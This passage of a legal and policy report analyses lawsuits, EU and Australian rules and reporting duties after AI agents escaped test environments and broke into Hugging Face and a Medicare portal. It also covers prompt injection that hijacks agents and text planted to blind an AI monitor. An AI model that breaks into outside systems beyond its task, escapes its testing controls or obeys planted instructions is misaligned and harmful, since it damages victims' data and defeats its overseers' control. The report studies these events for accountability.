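California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided most of these problems when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. State officials can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything, and the law covers unfair and deceptive practices as well as unlawful ones. To prove deception, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead the public, but he does not have to prove that anyone intended to hack Hugging Face.

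The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI:

- knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight
- ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack
- told the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant watch
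- obstructed his investigation by refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has tested any of this, and the two figures may cover different kinds of event. If they cover the same kind, the difference would support the deception claim better than anything the agents did at Hugging Face.

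OpenAI replied that Bonta seems to have singled it out for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. Its spokesperson also pointed to the technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and notices to affected organisations, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). The comparison with other developers is a reasonable complaint about fairness but a weak legal defence, and the tugboat owner in *The T.J. Hooper* lost with much the same argument. The later improvements may matter more, because a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made.

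The attorney general's other claim is public nuisance, which is interference with a right that a whole community shares, such as by blocking a road or polluting a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Public nuisance law is attractive because it lets a judge order the defendant to remove the danger. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to clean up lead paint in older houses, because they had promoted the paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta would similarly have to show that OpenAI knew about a danger, but he would not have to show that it knew about a particular break-in.

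It is less clear which public right OpenAI has interfered with. Hugging Face is a private company, so a break-in there is mainly a private wrong, even if many people use its site. Bonta tries to address this in his complaint by alleging similar attacks on other databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health records. Courts elsewhere have been sceptical of extending nuisance law to dangerous products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to hold Johnson & Johnson liable for nuisance over its opioid marketing. But Bonta is suing over OpenAI's own testing, which is closer to a factory leak than to a product that customers misuse.

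OpenAI's financial risk depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a million occasions on which someone in California saw a misleading safety claim, the maximum would be $5 billion. Such counting is plausible because in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based largely on the number of times it had communicated its message. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and restore money that people lost.

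Neither California case had produced a reported ruling by early December 2026. Hugging Face can still bring its own claims, with two years to sue under the CFAA and three under section 502.

### Tests before release under the AI Act

European legislators could have addressed this problem by requiring developers to contain dangerous tests, but Article 2(8) of the AI Act instead exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption lets a developer or university experiment without first meeting the rules for finished products. It expressly does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't use it to try out a medical system on patients.

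An attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify as real-world testing under the Act's definition, which covers temporary tests of an AI *system*, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI meant to test its models inside a simulation, and the agents left it by accident and for a purpose nobody intended. Read literally, the exclusion covers a developer that carefully arranges a trial with the public but not one that loses control of its experiment.

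According to MLex (2026), the European Commission's position is that a developer's internal use of a model, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market, which would end the exemption. The Commission plans to assess each incident separately. An explanatory passage of the Act gives this position some support. It suggests that a model its developer uses internally can count as on the market, except when the use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A research model that attacks outside systems and opens private datasets could fail to meet those conditions. But the passage mainly concerns companies that run their business on their own models, which is very different from a safety test.

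The argument is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tested alongside the research model and which also took part in the intrusion. If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, the exemption for work before release no longer applied to it. However, the research model carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI never planned to release that model.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption covers these incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the exemption can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Uuk's reading makes better policy, and the EU's top court usually interprets exceptions narrowly. But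 as worded, the exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market, not on where a test does harm. A short amendment ending the exemption when a test affects outside systems would be safer than waiting for the court to rule.

Even without the exemption, the AI Act would not compensate Hugging Face. The AI Office could fine OpenAI for failing to control systemic risks. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, was therefore somewhat too pessimistic when he told MLex that fines are the AI Office's strongest power and that it can't restrict models from the European market. But a recall has no effect on a model that the developer never released.

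Developers must still follow other EU and national law during exempt tests, including the GDPR and hacking laws. Under the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, a company can be liable if a senior manager's lack of supervision allowed someone under the company's authority to commit a hacking offence for its benefit. OpenAI's situation fits this rule quite well, except that the offence must be intentional and the offender must be a person.

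## Who must be told when an AI system fails?

OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed login details. Without that exchange, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue. Often nobody finds out that an AI system caused the harm, but people who argue about who should pay assume that someone has.

When a hijacked AI agent emails customer files to a stranger, the mail log shows an authorised account sending an ordinary message. If the business blames an employee, it has no reason to ask a court for the developer's test results, and the agent's seller doesn't learn that the agent needs repair. An unpublished incident also does little to help the next victim show that the failure was foreseeable.

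### Six sets of deadlines

Several laws require companies to report security failures, but they differ in who has to report what:

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | The product's manufacturer | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | The national cyber incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report later |
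| NIS2, Article 23 | An organisation in a listed sector | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, severe financial loss, or considerable damage to others | The national response team or regulator | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that decides how the data are used | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority; "without undue delay" for the people |
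| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
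| SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some deception of the developer by its model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |

The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026, even to products sold earlier. Article 73 of the AI Act has no practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't start until December 2027.

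The code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that signed it has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category includes the theft of model weights, so a developer may have to tell EU regulators about a theft that California law normally doesn't require it to report.

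These deadlines mostly run from when the company becomes aware of the problem. A company that barely monitors its agents can therefore report months later than a careful competitor and still meet the deadline.

### A hijacked agent at a hospital supplier

Suppose a company with 120 employees manages patient records for a hospital in the EU. It has installed an office agent on its own computers. A small software firm sells the agent, which runs on a large developer's model. On Monday the agent reads an email containing hidden instructions, sends 3,000 patients' records to a stranger and deletes a penicillin allergy from one patient's file. The company's staff notice on Wednesday.

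The GDPR applies most clearly. The supplier handles the records on the hospital's behalf, so it must tell the hospital about the breach without undue delay. The hospital's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator starts when it hears from the supplier, according to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities. The hospital must also tell the patients, because a leak of health records is likely to put them at high risk. The deletion of the allergy is also a breach, because the GDPR's definition includes unauthorised changes to data.

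The hospital probably has to send a warning under NIS2 within 24 hours. Nobody has been hurt, but a missing allergy could cause serious injury, and NIS2 covers incidents that are *capable* of causing considerable damage. The supplier may also have to send a warning if it counts as a managed service provider.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires the software firm to report within 24 hours of learning that an attacker has exploited its agent. But the supplier is the firm's customer, and the Act doesn't require customers to tell manufacturers anything. If the agent ran entirely in a browser, the firm would usually have no duty under the Act, even if it knew about the attack.

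Article 73 of the AI Act never applies, because answering email and keeping records are not high-risk uses. If the patient later died after a dose of penicillin, the model's developer would probably have ten days to report under the code of practice, starting when it learned that its model was involved. SB 53 might also apply after an injury, though lawyers could dispute whether a model obeying a stranger's email is a "loss of control".

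By the following Monday, the hospital, two regulators and 3,000 patients may know about the leak, but the two companies best placed to prevent another one will hear of it only if the supplier chooses to tell them. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell the component's maker. The model arguably counts as a component, but the requirement helps only if the manufacturer learns of the attack.

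Even the regulators may not learn that an AI system was involved. A GDPR notification must describe the nature of the breach, roughly how many people it affects, the likely consequences and the response. It doesn't have to name the software that sent the email, so the hospital could truthfully report that records went to the wrong recipient without mentioning the AI agent. Regulators could easily add a question to the form about whether an AI agent was involved. Legislators could also require any business that suffers such an attack to tell the agent's seller, as the AI Act will require of businesses that use high-risk systems.

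American health privacy law would leave the same gap, because neither the supplier nor the hospital would have to tell the developer. The supplier would have up to 60 days to tell the hospital. The hospital would have up to 60 days to tell the patients and, because there are more than 500 of them, the federal health department.

### The proposed single reporting point

The hospital in this example has to report one email to two authorities on two schedules. A bank would have the same problem, but would report under DORA instead of NIS2. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single reporting point, which ENISA would run. An organisation would enter the facts once, and the system would pass them to each authority entitled to them under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and the EU's laws on critical services and electronic identification.

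The proposal is part of a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the AI amendments that took effect in July 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. The reporting point would normally open 18 months after the law took effect, so companies will have to file separately until at least 2028. ENISA already has a narrower task under the Cyber Resilience Act, which is to run a platform where manufacturers file reports about their products.

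A single form would save the hospital some work while it deals with the leak. But the software firm and the developer would learn nothing from it, and the proposal leaves out the AI Act's incident reports. Under the same package, organisations would have to notify data protection authorities only of breaches likely to put people at *high* risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The hospital would still have to report its leak, but organisations would not have to report many smaller ones, some of which might be the first sign that attackers can hijack a popular agent.

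### The Medicare breach

An Australian case in 2026 shows how long a victim can wait to hear of a breach when only the intruder knows about it. Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed the events in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. According to the article, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

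OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It reported a "security vulnerability" that a model had used to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal files and created a small test file, but OpenAI had found no evidence that it saw patient records or personal information.

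Staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily inbox check and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The agent had also reached three other government systems in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

The email came 83 days after the break-in. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently hadn't identified the break-in, so a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have made no difference. For the other 29, it had a written record of the incident, and a 72-hour rule would have required an email by 15 August.

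No disclosure rule clearly applied. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, and its critical infrastructure law requires operators to report attacks on their own systems. Both put the duty on the victim, who in this case didn't know about the attack. SB 53 didn't help either, because nobody was injured. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) describes the same difficulty for American lawmakers, who must decide how to handle serious testing incidents that don't threaten an imminent catastrophe.

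In Europe, OpenAI might have had to report the incident by 17 August, because it signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks involving a model. But it could have argued that the AI Act's exemption for work before release covered an internal model. Any report would have gone to the AI Office, and the code does not require a developer to notify an organisation attacked by its agent.

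### What Australia plans

In September, the government ordered a rapid review of whether existing reporting duties, offences and penalties were sufficient for incidents involving AI, according to the *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October and described new security measures, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

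On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. It accepted all of them and announced a new AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that don't rapidly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

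The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. Bot Mutiny notes that the one on reporting is only for the government to "consider" mandatory reports with deadlines, which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as break-ins. Another is to protect developers that report incidents and near misses, with rules modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules. Those rules generally stop regulators from taking action against a company based on what it tells the cybersecurity agencies about an attack.

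Confidentiality makes sense for reports of near misses, which outsiders would otherwise never hear about, but it is harder to justify for a completed break-in. The victim needs to know what happened, and a developer shouldn't be able to keep facts out of a lawsuit by sending them to a government agency first. A sensible law would keep the report itself confidential but still require the developer to tell the victim.

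The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors wouldn't have to find a human who intended the break-in, a requirement that makes the American hacking law so hard to use. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said it should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The country already has a similar offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials.

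Much would depend on what counts as a reasonable step. OpenAI could point to its review of billions of runs, and a prosecutor could ask why no monitoring tool had stopped the agent in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the proposed laws would have covered the Medicare breach.

### The White House demand

The American government has asked AI companies for incident reports without passing a law. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told the companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, according to Stanciuc. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent police a false tip during testing. The group warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated".

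Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can create a legal duty for a private company, so ignoring the demand in a statement like this would not itself break the law. Large developers will probably comply anyway, because refusing would be risky. The administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June, and the FTC has been investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI.

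But informal pressure is a poor substitute for a rule. A small company can't know whether the demand applies to it, and an official can be strict with one developer and lenient with another. The demand also doesn't give victims a right to see the reports.

### Recording the flaw

Reporting an incident to a regulator is separate from warning everyone who runs the same software. Security staff give that warning mainly through CVE, a public catalogue that assigns a number to each known vulnerability. A hospital can check the catalogue against a list of its own software and install the fixes for any entries that match. EchoLeak and the Oracle flaw behind the 2025 thefts both had CVE numbers.

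This works only if an entry identifies something the hospital can look up. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets requirements for AI companies that want to assign catalogue numbers to flaws they find in other people's software. They must identify the product by its repository or download, list the affected versions, and propose a fix or other protection where feasible. If the product's vendor assigns its own numbers, as many large vendors do, the AI company must leave the decision to the vendor.

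A general weakness in a language model fits this format badly. Dozens of products may use the model, each with different permissions, and the developer may change it without giving customers a new version number. There may also be no fix to install, and although the catalogue accepts flaws without one, such an entry is much less useful to a hospital.

Prompt injection has had its own category since at least 2025 in CWE, a companion list that sorts flaws by their underlying cause. The category, CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts in a way that means the model cannot tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. In mid-October 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a European vulnerability database, listed 19 entries in that category. The whole catalogue has more than 300,000 entries.

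Those entries mostly describe flaws in the software around a model. In one, a logged-in user of GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, could run commands under other people's names by planting text in an AI agent's instructions. GitLab listed three repaired versions. In another, a crafted prompt could bypass human approval of actions in Amazon's tools for building agents, and Amazon told users to upgrade. Neither company had to make a model that resists hidden instructions. An entry for MoviePilot, an open-source media program, listed the affected versions but no repaired one.

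The count of nineteen entries is a poor measure of how common the problem is. Whoever writes an entry can file it under an older class, such as command injection. A vendor that runs its product online can fix a flaw quietly without requesting a number for it, and a vendor that doesn't consider prompt injection a vulnerability won't request one.

The catalogue's managers have more urgent problems. More than 700 people registered for a July 2026 forum on the large number of flaws that AI tools now find in ordinary software. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), some participants had seen reports increase tenfold or more, and backlogs and burnout were common. One speaker stressed that CVE exists to solve a naming problem. Participants found gaps in how entries identify products, but didn't clearly agree on how far the programme should change. Prompt attacks came up only briefly, among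 the new risks that some people mentioned in a survey.

### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

Security researchers disagree about what an entry should describe. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker argues that about 95% of the time prompt injection is only a way of delivering an attack, and that the real flaw is what the application lets the model do next, such as sending email without approval. He also complains that companies that pay researchers for finding flaws sometimes reject a report as a duplicate because an earlier one mentioned prompt injection, even though the two flaws need different fixes.

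He allows an exception for systems whose only job is to make a judgement. If an attacker can write text into a security log that makes an AI monitor ignore a real threat, restricting the monitor's permissions won't help. Having a human check every log entry would make the monitor unnecessary.

Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replies that the industry has always called the equivalent database flaw a vulnerability, because the database couldn't distinguish commands from a visitor's text. He argues that a weakness is still a weakness when an organisation has to accept it, just as the Pope is more vulnerable when he walks among crowds even though his job requires it. Miessler also worries that engineers who call the problem inherent will stop looking for designs that avoid it. He concedes that a researcher who wants a reward should demonstrate a specific attack and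 its effect.

The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a vulnerability favours Miessler's side of the disagreement. It covers a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, even if nobody can repair it. A manufacturer that knows attackers are hijacking its agent therefore can't avoid giving the 24-hour warning by calling prompt injection a mere delivery route.

Thacker's approach is better for deciding what the report should say. Under the Act, the manufacturer's final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. If the software firm in the hospital example reports only that its model follows hidden instructions, such a measure may never become available, so the final report may never be due. The firm could instead report that its agent sends patient records to unknown addresses without approval. It can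 then add an approval step, tell its other customers to install the update and file the final report two weeks later.
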